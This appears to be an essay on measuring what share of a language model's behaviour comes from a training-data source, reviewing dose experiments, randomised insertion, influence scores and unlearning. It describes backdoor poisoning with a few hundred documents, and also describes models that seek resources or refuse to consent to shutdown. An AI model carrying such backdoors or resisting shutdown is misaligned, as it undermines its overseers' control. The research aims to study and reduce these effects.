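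However, all the runs were equally long, so models trained on a higher proportion of unsafe images also processed more of them in total. To separate the effect of the proportion from that of the total, Friedrich and colleagues trained the model with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. Its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, although it had processed as many unsafe images as the model at 1.2%. This suggests that the proportion matters more than the total, but the comparison lacks a model trained for twice as long with no unsafe images. Rates had been falling during training, from 33.5% to 15.6% in the model without unsafe images, so the longer training might have lowered the rate while the extra unsafe images raised it.

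Experiments on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training corpus, suggest, however, that the number of documents can matter more than their share of the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to study backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In the main test, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

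Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. At proportions from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their proportion when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says the finding applies to simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours, so it may not extend to more complex ones.

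Models almost never produce gibberish in response to a trigger they haven't trained on, so practically all of the behaviour is due to the poisoned documents. We can't infer from this what removing only some of them would do, because that depends on how many remain. The backdoor works with 500 or 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. A filter that catches 80% of them would therefore be enough if there were originally 500, since 100 would remain, but not if there were 2,000, since 400 would remain. Under a proportion rule, only the proportion filtered out would matter, not the original number of poisoned documents or the size of the corpus.

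In language models, a source's proportion of the training data can also matter more than its count. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed short biographies of invented people with web text and tested how many facts the models learned. A model with 410 million parameters answered about 80% of the questions correctly when biographies made up 40% of the mixture. At 30%, it learned almost nothing, so cutting the dose by a quarter removed nearly all the knowledge. More training didn't make up for a low proportion. At 20%, a model with 70 million parameters had still learned almost none of the facts after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

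Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model can't store everything, so training favours whatever reduces its prediction errors most. Below some proportion of the data, storing the biographies reduces errors less than storing other material. This threshold was lower for larger models. When fewer people were included, each biography appeared more often, so the models memorised more biographies in total. A backdoor needs far less capacity than facts about hundreds of thousands of people, which may be why a few hundred documents are enough to create one.

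Recent theory suggests that competition from other training data also matters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which each example affects only one of many features. A single poisoned example can outweigh the clean ones for a feature that has only a few, but clean examples dilute the poison when every feature has plenty of them. In one worked case, cutting the proportion of poison by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 when clean data is scarce and by a factor of 100 when it is ample. A trigger that never occurs in ordinary text resembles a feature with no clean examples, so adding more ordinary text wouldn't dilute it. This is only an analogy, because the theory is about how much worse a model gets on clean data, not how often it shows a behaviour.

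Another theoretical paper, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), addresses backdoors directly. In its simple statistical model, the trigger must be stronger when poisoned examples make up less of the data. If their proportion falls 10,000-fold, the trigger must be 100 times stronger for a model with fixed features, but only 10 times stronger for one that learns its features during training. The proportion still matters, but its effect might be too weak to notice over the range of sizes that Souly and colleagues tested.

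For text about dangerous AI, the proportion of the corpus seems more likely to matter than the number of documents. Ordinary corpora contain many other descriptions of how AI systems behave, which could compete with the frightening ones. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI, the rate of harmful choices fell sharply, as one would expect if the two kinds of text compete. But they used only one corpus size, so their experiment can't separate the effect of proportion from the effect of count. Researchers could separate them by training models on corpora of two different sizes, first keeping the proportion of AI text the same across both, then keeping the number of AI documents the same.

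### Thresholds that depend on the test

The same model can have two different dose curves. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on 6,000 medical questions, varying the proportion with subtly harmful answers. Kaplan then tested whether the model would turn down opportunities to gain more resources or influence than its task needed. The table gives the fall in the proportion of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with a model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

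| Harmful answers in the training set | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 15 |
| 75% | 1 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 36 |
| 100% | 12 | 43 |

When the model could reason before answering, training sets with up to 75% harmful answers produced no detectable change. With reasoning switched off, the effect grew steadily as the proportion rose. Halving the proportion from 100% would remove nearly the whole effect with reasoning on and about two thirds of it with reasoning off. In the image results, by contrast, nearly halving the highest dose removed less than a tenth of the excess. The fine-tuning doses here are far larger than almost any single source's share of a pretraining corpus, so the position of the threshold won't carry over to pretraining, but the effect of a pretraining source might also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. A developer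 who tested only with reasoning on would wrongly conclude that a training set with 75% harmful answers had no effect.

### When more of the source reduces the behaviour

A filter could remove the most openly harmful documents first instead of removing text at random, but these aren't necessarily the most influential. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models on four kinds of harmful data and measured how often they gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The rate was 0.1% for insecure code, the least openly harmful kind, 21.7% for bad medical advice, 13.9% for risky financial advice, and only 6.4% for dangerous advice about extreme sports, the most openly harmful kind. The datasets also differ in subject, and the comparison used one seed, so how openly harmful the data is may not explain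 the pattern. This isn't a dose curve in the usual sense, because it compares kinds of data at a full dose rather than different amounts.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a reversal as the amount of a source changes. The researchers trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each corpus. Before any correction, the average toxicity score on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 41.4 with no 4chan posts to 49.5 when they made up 10% of the corpus.

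After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the scores followed a different curve:

| 4chan in the pretraining corpus | Toxicity score after correction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 |
| 5% | 33.9 |
| 10% | 27.5 |
| 15% | 26.9 |
| 20% | 29.3 |

Li, Chen and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes the toxicity easier to suppress. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations detected toxic text slightly more accurately in a model trained with 25% 4chan data than in one trained without it. The reversal also appeared when the researchers adjusted the activations directly to reduce toxicity, but it was much weaker after fine-tuning on example answers, with scores staying between 37.5 and 39.3.

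According to the impact formula and the scores in the table, a developer whose training data is 20% 4chan would reduce toxicity by about 8% by cutting that share to 15%, but increase it by 32% by removing 4chan entirely. The reduction is the less reliable figure because it is only 2.5 points, and the researchers trained just two models at each dose and give no margin of error for the scores. They also added the 4chan posts without removing anything else, so the models with more 4chan trained on more text overall.

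## Randomising documents within one training run

Training enough full models to estimate one share precisely takes a lot of compute. Another design needs only one run and treats the documents or facts inside it as the subjects. The researcher collects a set of texts, randomly chooses which ones go into the corpus, trains one model, and tests it on all the texts, including the ones left out.

Suppose a researcher invents 2,000 people and adds the biographies of a random 1,000 to the corpus. The trained model correctly answers 40% of questions about those 1,000 people. It also gets 10% right for the other 1,000, by guessing from their names. The 30-point difference, or 75% of the correct answers about the first group, is due to the biographies. Both groups are tested on the same model, so differences in seed, training recipe or corpus between runs can't distort the comparison. Random assignment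 also guards against confounders such as fame, which makes real people appear more often in a corpus and makes facts about them easier to guess.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used this design to study memorisation. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into ordinary web text, and randomly assigned each one a number of copies between 0 and 256. The insertions took up only 0.08% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. One run therefore gives a whole dose curve, whereas Friedrich and colleagues had to train a separate image model for each dose. When the corpus was 500 billion tokens, models memorised texts less well at the same number of copies, so memorisation depends on a text's share of the corpus as well as its number of copies.

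### Ten experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained an OLMo 2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, which took 15 days on eight H100 chips, and changed 1.8% of the data. One experiment added texts about fictional entities, another added mathematics problems, and a third planted a backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt. Five of the ten were attempts to reproduce earlier findings, and the same patterns appeared in all five.

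Some of the experiments have a comparison group inside the run. For example, Bordt and Pawelczyk added 17,000 benchmark questions with their answers to the training data, repeating each between 4 and 144 times, and left out another 10,000. The model got 55% of the omitted questions right. It did about one percentage point better on questions repeated four times and 19 points better on those repeated 144 times. The inserted copies thus account for about 2% of the correct answers to questions repeated four times and 26% for those repeated 144 times. These shares are not corrected for guessing.

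Other outcomes need a second model for comparison. The mathematics experiment replaced 0.09% of the training data with 500,000 synthetic word problems, and the model then solved 51.5% of new five-step problems. A matching OLMo 2 model, trained on the same batches without any of the ten experiments, solved 5.8%. This is an ordinary comparison of two runs, except that all ten experiments use the same pair. If the added problems caused the whole difference, they account for 89% of the first model's correct answers, but the other nine experiments might have contributed.

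Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore define when experiments are independent. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a run that contains the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if, for every i and every set T of the others,

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

If this holds, the effect of experiment i can be estimated as its outcome in the run with all ten minus its outcome in the run with none. Ten experiments have 1,024 possible combinations, so checking the condition with full training runs is out of the question. Bordt and Pawelczyk use a cheaper test:

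1. Take a saved copy of a partly trained model.
2. Train it for 100 more steps, with one experiment's data making up about 1% of the text.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments.
4. Repeat this for each experiment, and once with all of them together.

The resulting table shows how much each experiment's data changes every other experiment's outcome. To judge which changes are larger than chance would produce, the researchers measured how much the scores fluctuate over 2,000 steps of normal training.

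The researchers first tried the test on standard benchmarks, where they expected to find dependence. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant effects among the experiments themselves, and the results were similar for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The test uses a concentrated dose, so it can also detect interactions that would be too weak to matter in the full run. The 17,000 inserted questions had little effect on accuracy on the omitted benchmark questions, which was 55.2% in the model with the experiments and 55.5% in the one without.

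The test didn't work for one of the ten experiments, in which Bordt and Pawelczyk removed 1,000 passages from the corpus and checked whether the model could still complete them word for word. It completed 74.4% of them, so even if a model trained on the passages completed every one, at most 25.6% of its completions would be attributable to them. Withholding a passage for 100 steps has no measurable effect on a model that has already trained on it, so the short test can't detect how this experiment affects the others. Estimating the attributable fraction for a natural pretraining source also involves removing text. The test is therefore useful for checking several additions to a corpus, but it can't show that several ablations are safe to combine.

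Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend their approach for outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the data. They warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviours or change a large part of the corpus. Filtering out text about AI, as Tice and colleagues did, would therefore be a poor candidate for this approach.

### A coin toss for each pair of documents

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, saved the cost of a control run by using one that the Allen Institute for AI had already released. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of an OLMo 2 model with about a billion parameters. The institute had published the starting model, the data and the seed that fixes the data's order, so they could train their model on the same text in the same order, except at the 0.2% of positions where they substituted their own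 documents.

Most of these documents were arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The researchers discarded any document intended to be new to OLMo 2 that overlapped with the model's earlier training data by 40 words or more. They then formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and how well the model could already predict them. A coin toss decided which document in each pair went into the training data and which stayed out.

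The outcome is the average log-probability that a model gives to each token of a document. A document's gain is its score in the new model minus its score in the released one, and the effect of inclusion is

average over pairs of (gain of the included document − gain of its partner)

For the main group of 4,832 pairs, in which the model trained once on a document that was new to it, the effect was 0.0221 on the natural-log scale, with a standard error of 0.0004. This makes each token about 2% more probable, and a 100-token passage about nine times as probable. Averages of log-probabilities can't be turned into a share of a behaviour rate, but they can reveal effects too small to change any answer.

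The standard error is small because there are thousands of pairs. It doesn't measure how much the effect would vary if the researchers repeated the run with another seed. The average also doesn't apply to every document, since the included document had the smaller gain in about 15% of pairs.

For arXiv papers, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 for one copy to 0.159 for eight and 0.726 for 32. It showed no sign of the flattening that Friedrich and colleagues found for unsafe images, though their outcome was a rate rather than a log-probability.

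Banaei and colleagues then gave both models the full official post-training. After training on example conversations, 70% of the average effect remained, compared with 90% after training on pairs of better and worse answers and 89% after reinforcement learning. But the set of documents that showed the effect changed considerably. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32, so the average is a much better guide to the finished assistant than any one document's result.

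### When training on one document affects another

The documents randomly left out of training also became more probable. Left-out arXiv papers gained 0.042, nearly twice the extra 0.023 that arXiv papers gained from being included. Left-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.011 and StackExchange posts 0.007. Chance differences between runs probably don't explain these gains, because two official runs with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 on average. ArXiv papers supplied 90% of the inserted tokens, and training on some of them apparently made the model better at predicting others.

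Statisticians call this interference, meaning that the treatment of one subject changes the outcome of another. Most formulas for randomised experiments assume that it doesn't happen. If aᵢ records whether document i is in the training data, the assumption is

Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = Yᵢ(aᵢ)

so the outcome for a document depends only on whether that document was included.

Vaccine researchers have long worked with outcomes that break this assumption. As Halloran (2024) recounts in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, Ronald Ross described "dependent happenings" in 1916, events whose frequency depends on how many people they have already affected. A vaccinated person is less likely to infect their neighbours, so an unvaccinated neighbour is also safer. The next table shows typhoid cases a year per 1,000 people in a Kolkata trial that Deen and Clemens (2021) review in *Assessment of Vaccine Herd Protection*.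 Researchers offered a typhoid vaccine in a randomly chosen half of 80 neighbourhoods and a hepatitis A vaccine in the others.

| | Typhoid vaccine neighbourhoods | Hepatitis A vaccine neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| People who took the vaccine offered | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| People who didn't | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Everyone | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people in the typhoid vaccine neighbourhoods alone (0.9 against 0.7) hides the vaccine's benefit for two reasons. First, people who accepted a vaccine were at higher risk to begin with, as the hepatitis A neighbourhoods show. Randomising individuals would have prevented this problem. Second, the vaccine also protected people who hadn't taken it, reducing their rate from 1.3 to 0.7, and this effect would have remained even if individuals had been randomised. In a cholera trial in Bangladesh that did randomise individuals, people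 given a placebo had 7 cases per 1,000 where few of their neighbours were vaccinated and 1.5 where many were.

In vaccine research, the direct effect compares treated and untreated people in the same population. The indirect effect compares untreated people in a treated population with people in an untreated one, and the total effect compares treated people with people in an untreated population. For Banaei and colleagues' arXiv papers, the indirect and total effects can be calculated only with the released control run. The direct effect is 0.023, the indirect effect 0.042 and the total effect 0.065, so the comparison within pairs captures only about 36% of the rise in an included paper's log-probability.

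König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that interference is a central threat to all single-run designs, just as confounding is a central threat to comparisons of public models. Every document in a run changes the parameters that the model uses to process every other document. They call the assumption of no interference "strained" in this setting and note that researchers have discussed it little. Their argument carries some weight because the two researchers who wrote *Train Once, Answer All* are among the paper's four authors.

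Shared parameters don't make the interference equally strong for every pair of documents. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, work out the simplest case, a linear model fitted by least squares. Adding one item changes the error on another by

γ x₁ᵀ K⁻¹ x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the features of the two items, K summarises the features of the other training data, and γ is a number that depends on the items and the fitted model. The middle part is zero when the items are unrelated in a particular sense, so that learning one reveals nothing about the other. In experiments on image classifiers, choosing dissimilar items reduced interference. Dagréou and colleagues were designing privacy tests, where researchers can pick any items they like. Someone studying a pretraining source has less freedom, because its documents usually resemble one another, and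 that resemblance may be the reason for suspecting the source.

### Dispositions that spread to every prompt

Suppose a forum has posts about AI systems that resist being shut down, set in 200 workplaces. A researcher tosses a coin for each workplace, includes the posts about 100 of them in the training data, and asks the trained model what it would do in all 200. The model picks the harmful action 45% of the time, both in workplaces from the included posts and in the others. The within-run difference is zero, so the estimated share of this behaviour that comes from the forum is also zero.

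Now suppose that without any of these posts, the same training would have produced a model that picks the harmful action 9% of the time. The true share of harmful choices due to the included posts is then (45 − 9)/45, or 80%. The model learned from the posts that AI systems resist shutdown, and this affected its answers about every workplace. Adding more workplaces would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong estimate.

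In general, let b be the rate without the source, g the rise on all prompts, and l the further rise on prompts tied to the included documents. The two shares are

within-run share = l / (b + g + l)

true share = (g + l) / (b + g + l)

They agree only when g is zero. The table shows this for several invented cases.

| Outcome | Rate without the source | Rate for omitted documents | Rate for included documents | Within-run share | True share |
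|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of invented biographies | 10% | 10% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| General disposition | 9% | 45% | 45% | 0% | 80% |
| Mostly general, partly local | 9% | 40% | 45% | 11% | 80% |
| Recall with crowding out | 20% | 10% | 40% | 75% | 50% |

Outcomes like the one in the first row suit within-run randomisation. Reading one invented person's biography gives the model little help with another person's birthplace, so g should be close to zero. Tendencies such as avoiding shutdown are more like the outcomes in the second and third rows. These outcomes differ in degree, and the arXiv results show that even the log-probability of a particular document can have a large general component.

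When the general effect has the same sign as the local one, the within-run share is an underestimate and can serve as a lower bound. Similarly, *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* shows that the cases a vaccination programme averts directly are a lower bound on all the cases it averts, provided that the indirect effect isn't harmful.

In the last row of the table, the within-run share is too high because g is negative. Storing the included facts uses capacity that the model would otherwise use for facts learned from other text. Gu and colleagues found that small models can store only some of the biographies in their training data, which makes a negative g plausible when a source is large.

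A within-run comparison can also miss effects that depend on combinations of documents. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) gives an extreme example: a program that reports whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any single entry changes the result, but if every entry is set by a coin toss, the result gives no information about any one of them. Similarly, if a behaviour appeared only when two documents were both present or both absent, and a coin toss decided whether to include each one, the comparison would show no average effect for either.

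Randomising larger groups, as the Kolkata researchers did with neighbourhoods, is a partial remedy. A researcher could include or omit all the documents on a topic together, so that spillover between similar documents would count as part of the effect. This assumes what *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* calls partial interference, in which people affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. Topics in a corpus have no such boundaries, so randomising them would recover some of the spillover among arXiv papers but would still miss a disposition that reaches every topic.

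Measuring a general disposition therefore requires a training run without the source. Banaei and colleagues' approach could reduce the compute this takes. A researcher could add text about dangerous AI to OLMo 2's midtraining, test the resulting model on every scenario, and use the official run as the control. This would estimate the effect of adding text to a corpus that already contains a lot of text about AI, which could be much smaller than the effect of removing all of it. The unit of study would also be the training run again, so having thousands of documents would no longer make the estimate precise. But the institute has released midtraining runs with three different seeds, which would give a rough measure of how much the behaviour varies by chance before any new model is trained.

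## Estimating the share from influence scores

Randomising documents still requires a training run, and the researcher has to choose the documents before it starts. Influence scores, which estimate the effect of slightly reweighting one document, need only a finished model and its training text. A researcher could estimate a forum's share of a behaviour by adding up the scores of all its posts, but tests of the separate steps in this calculation suggest that the answer could be badly wrong. No published study appears to have carried out the whole calculation for a pretraining source.

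### The effect of one document

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, apply a derivation from classical statistics to language models. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts a document z. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over N documents:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

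Now give one document z an extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Call the new best parameters θ(ε). At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so we can differentiate it with respect to ε. At ε = 0 the result is

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The last step is to choose a measure of behaviour f, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer, and apply the chain rule:

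influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The term on the right is the document gradient. Training on the document moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which explains the minus sign. The inverse Hessian makes this movement larger in directions where the average loss is flat, because moving that way barely affects the model's predictions on other documents. The term on the left is the query gradient, which points in the direction that raises f fastest. A document gets a high score if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the harmful answer more probable.

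Each document starts with a weight of 1/N, so removing one means setting ε to −1/N. The predicted change in f is then −1/N times that document's influence.

A model with one parameter, θ, illustrates how accurate the prediction is. If the loss on a number x is (θ − x)²/2, the best θ is the average of the data, H is 1, and the influence of x on θ is x − θ*. Take ten numbers that average 5, one of which is 14. The formula predicts that removing the 14 lowers the average by 9/10, to 4.1, but the remaining nine numbers average 4.

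### What large models break

The derivation assumes that one best set of parameters exists and that training reaches it. In a large model, many sets of parameters can fit the data equally well, in which case H may have no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the slope isn't zero, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

Grosse and colleagues replace H with G + λI, where G approximates the Hessian but has no negative curvature, and λ is a small positive number that limits movement in flat directions. The resulting scores approximate the quantity that Bae and colleagues identified, in which the model stays close to its current parameters and predictions. Grosse and colleagues tested their scores against that quantity, not against retraining. They expect the scores to miss cases where different data would have reorganised the model's internal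 computation. Removing a large source from the start of pretraining could have that effect.

### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the largest that Grosse and colleagues studied, G has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They avoid building it by using an approximation called EK-FAC, which works in four steps:

1. Treat the layers of the network as independent, so that each has its own block of G.
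2. Approximate each block by combining two much smaller matrices, one calculated from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs.
3. Find the main directions of the small matrices, and measure how much the gradients vary along each direction.
4. Add λ to each of these measurements and divide by the result, which does the work of inverting the whole matrix.

The researcher multiplies the query gradient by this inverse once and reuses the product for every document. Each document still needs its own gradient, so Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

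One of their queries was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage they found was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential passage was about a man close to death in a desert, and a third was about a person living with chronic illness. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages only shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the query, and one was about Anglican bishops. If the larger model's scores are right, a filter for text about AI would catch the Hal scene but miss two other passages that influenced the response.

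TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compresses the gradients so that researchers can store and reuse them. For a document or query z, it computes

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

G here is a vector for one text, not the matrix in EK-FAC. Dividing by √V stops parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating. P is a random projection that reduces billions of numbers to 65,536. R reduces the weight of directions that many examples share, such as those produced by the wording of a question template. The score is the cosine of the angle between the document's vector and the query's, so it lies between −1 and 1.

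Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to score all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) in the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters, which required storing 87 terabytes of vectors. To test the scores, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the ten top-ranked passages for about 5,400 factual prompts. This raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 percentage points on average. Passages chosen by BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, raised it by only 0.83 points, although they were more likely to state the fact. This is good evidence that TrackStar finds text that affects the model. But the test measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of never having trained on it.

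### From scores to a share

For scenarios with two options, the remaining calculation would go as follows. Here f is the log-odds of the harmful option.

1. For each prompt, add up the influence of every document in the source, counting repeats, and divide by N. This gives s, the predicted fall in the log-odds if the source were removed.
2. If other text would replace the source, subtract its predicted effect from s.
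3. Take the prompt's present log-odds ℓ and compute the new probability of the harmful option, 1/(1 + exp(s − ℓ)).
4. Average these probabilities over all prompts to get R₀, the rate without the source.
5. Calculate the attributable fraction from R₀ and the present average, R₁.

The conversion in step 3 has to be done separately for each prompt. Suppose the scores predict a fall of 0.375 in log-odds on every prompt. If the model gives the harmful option a probability of 45% on every prompt, the rate falls to 36%, and the source's share is 20%. If instead the model gives it 99% on 45 of 100 prompts and 1% on the other 55, the rate falls only from 45.1% to 44.7%, and the share is less than 1%.

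The share is harder to estimate for longer responses, because the same behaviour can be worded in many ways and each influence score applies to only one wording. A researcher could sample many harmful responses and adjust each by its predicted change in probability, but an error of 1 in a predicted log-probability makes the probability wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

### Why the sum can be wrong

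In the example with ten numbers, if a researcher removes a proportion p of the data, the formula predicts only (1 − p) times the true change. The prediction is 10% too small for a tenth of the data and 50% too small for half. A neural network has no such simple rule, because removing a lot of text also changes the gradients and the Hessian. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, cite conflicting evidence on predictions for groups of examples. Koh and colleagues found in 2019 that predicted group effects correlated well with real ones, while Basu and colleagues argued in 2020 that removing many examples moves the parameters too far for a straight-line approximation. Both can be right, since predictions that are all half the true size still correlate perfectly with the true effects.

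Interactions between documents cause a different error. Two posts that teach the same thing can each have an effect of zero, even if removing both would eliminate the behaviour. One response is to use Shapley values, which average a source's effect over different combinations of other sources. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) argue in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* that reasoning skills are especially likely to depend on groups of documents, because a student of mathematics needs a whole set of connected ideas.

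Text that the model has learned well can also score too low. The gradient of the usual training loss on a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so at p = 0.99 this factor makes the gradient a hundred times smaller. A post that taught the model a phrase early in training could therefore have an influence score near zero by the end. Chang and colleagues suspect that something similar explains why TrackStar found fewer relevant passages for the most common facts.

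Some documents within a source can raise the rate of a behaviour while others lower it. Matlin and colleagues warn in their position paper that broad categories can hide such effects. The attributable fraction needs only the net effect, so letting opposing effects cancel is correct in principle, but it magnifies relative errors. If some posts raise the behaviour rate by 30 points and others lower it by 28, the source's net effect is 2 points, and a 10% error in either total can reverse its sign.

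Finally, TrackStar scores have no units. Scaling every vector to the same length removes the information about how far a document moves the parameters, so the sum of the scores doesn't predict any change in f. Undoing the scaling doesn't solve this. When Chang and colleagues dropped it along with the R correction, long irrelevant passages ranked highest, and the extra training step raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.04 points. A researcher could instead remove a few sources, retrain, and work out how many points the behaviour changes per unit of score, but the scores were meant to avoid those training runs.

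### Removing the documents with the highest scores

The most direct test is to remove the highest-scoring documents and train again. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) did this for toxic language in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score every training example by its average influence on a set of toxic completions. They then removed between 1% and 50% of the examples, starting with the most influential, and trained new models from scratch.

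Removing up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose by 21%, and its accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%. The attributable fraction is therefore at most 10% for the top tenth of examples and about a third for the top half.

Simpler filters found text that had a larger effect on toxicity. For each prompt, Coalson and colleagues generated 25 completions and recorded whether any was toxic. The table shows the results for the 160-million-parameter model, with shares calculated from the published rates.

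| Change to training | Prompts with a toxic completion | Share due to the filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | – |
| Examples with banned words replaced by clean text | 39.0% | 30% |
| Examples a classifier rated as toxic replaced by clean text | 30.4% | 46% |

Neither filter made perplexity worse. The researchers also used the classifier to judge the completions, so the comparison favours it over the list of banned words.

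Coalson and colleagues attribute the weak result to two problems with whole-document scores. Common words and punctuation add to a document's score even though they are unrelated to toxicity, and a document can contain one toxic sentence among thousands of harmless words. They therefore subtracted each document's influence on non-toxic completions and scored individual tokens. From these they selected about 2% of the tokens, favouring documents with many high scores and including the tokens next to each high-scoring one.

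Training with these token scores reduced the proportion of prompts with a toxic completion from 56.0% to 5.4%. Across four models, the proportion fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. The researchers trained the models to give the selected tokens a low probability instead of removing them, because they judged that removal alone would leave too much toxic text behind. The reduction therefore doesn't show that the tokens account for 90% of the toxicity, since a model that has learned to avoid certain words differs from one that never trained on them. Penalizing the tokens also raised perplexity, from 25.8 to 26.8 in the smallest model and from 18.7 to 22.2 in one with a billion parameters.

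Scoring can take a lot of compute. Coalson and colleagues estimate that scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on an H100 chip. Using the 160-million-parameter model and several shortcuts cuts this to 7.5 hours, and the tokens it selected worked about as well for larger models. Even at that speed, scoring all 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's corpus would take about 44,000 hours, more than twice as long as one of Tice and colleagues' full training runs. Researchers therefore usually score a sample.

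### Unlearning instead of retraining

Researchers have also tried to imitate the effect of removing text by making a trained model forget it. The usual method is gradient ascent, which reverses training by adjusting the parameters to make the text less probable. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues used it on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to study 48 sets of text, such as books, Wikipedia and code in particular programming languages. Whenever predictions on other text got worse, they paused the unlearning and trained the model on that text until its predictions recovered.

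They then compared scores on 31 benchmarks and reported the change as a fraction of the original score. This is the attributable fraction with its sign reversed, except that it uses the unlearned model in place of a model that never trained on the text, a substitution that is hard to justify.

In one test, they made the model unlearn Wikipedia's mathematics pages. The table shows its perplexity on several subjects.

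| Wikipedia subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.60 | 28.14 |
| Physics | 5.48 | 10.64 |
| Chemistry | 5.47 | 7.75 |
| History | 5.41 | 6.06 |
| Linguistics | 5.85 | 5.97 |

Zhao and colleagues regard this as a sign of precision, because performance fell more in subjects closer to mathematics. But a model that had never trained on these pages would still have learned mathematics from textbooks, papers and other websites, so it might do almost as well in physics. Without such a model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the damage to physics comes from removing the pages' influence and how much comes from the unlearning method.

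The stopping rule makes overshooting likely. Zhao and colleagues stopped when the model predicted the mathematics pages as badly as it had originally predicted the same pages cut into short pieces and shuffled. A model that had never trained on the pages would still know English grammar, and probably most of the vocabulary, so it should predict the intact pages better than the original model predicted the shuffled ones.

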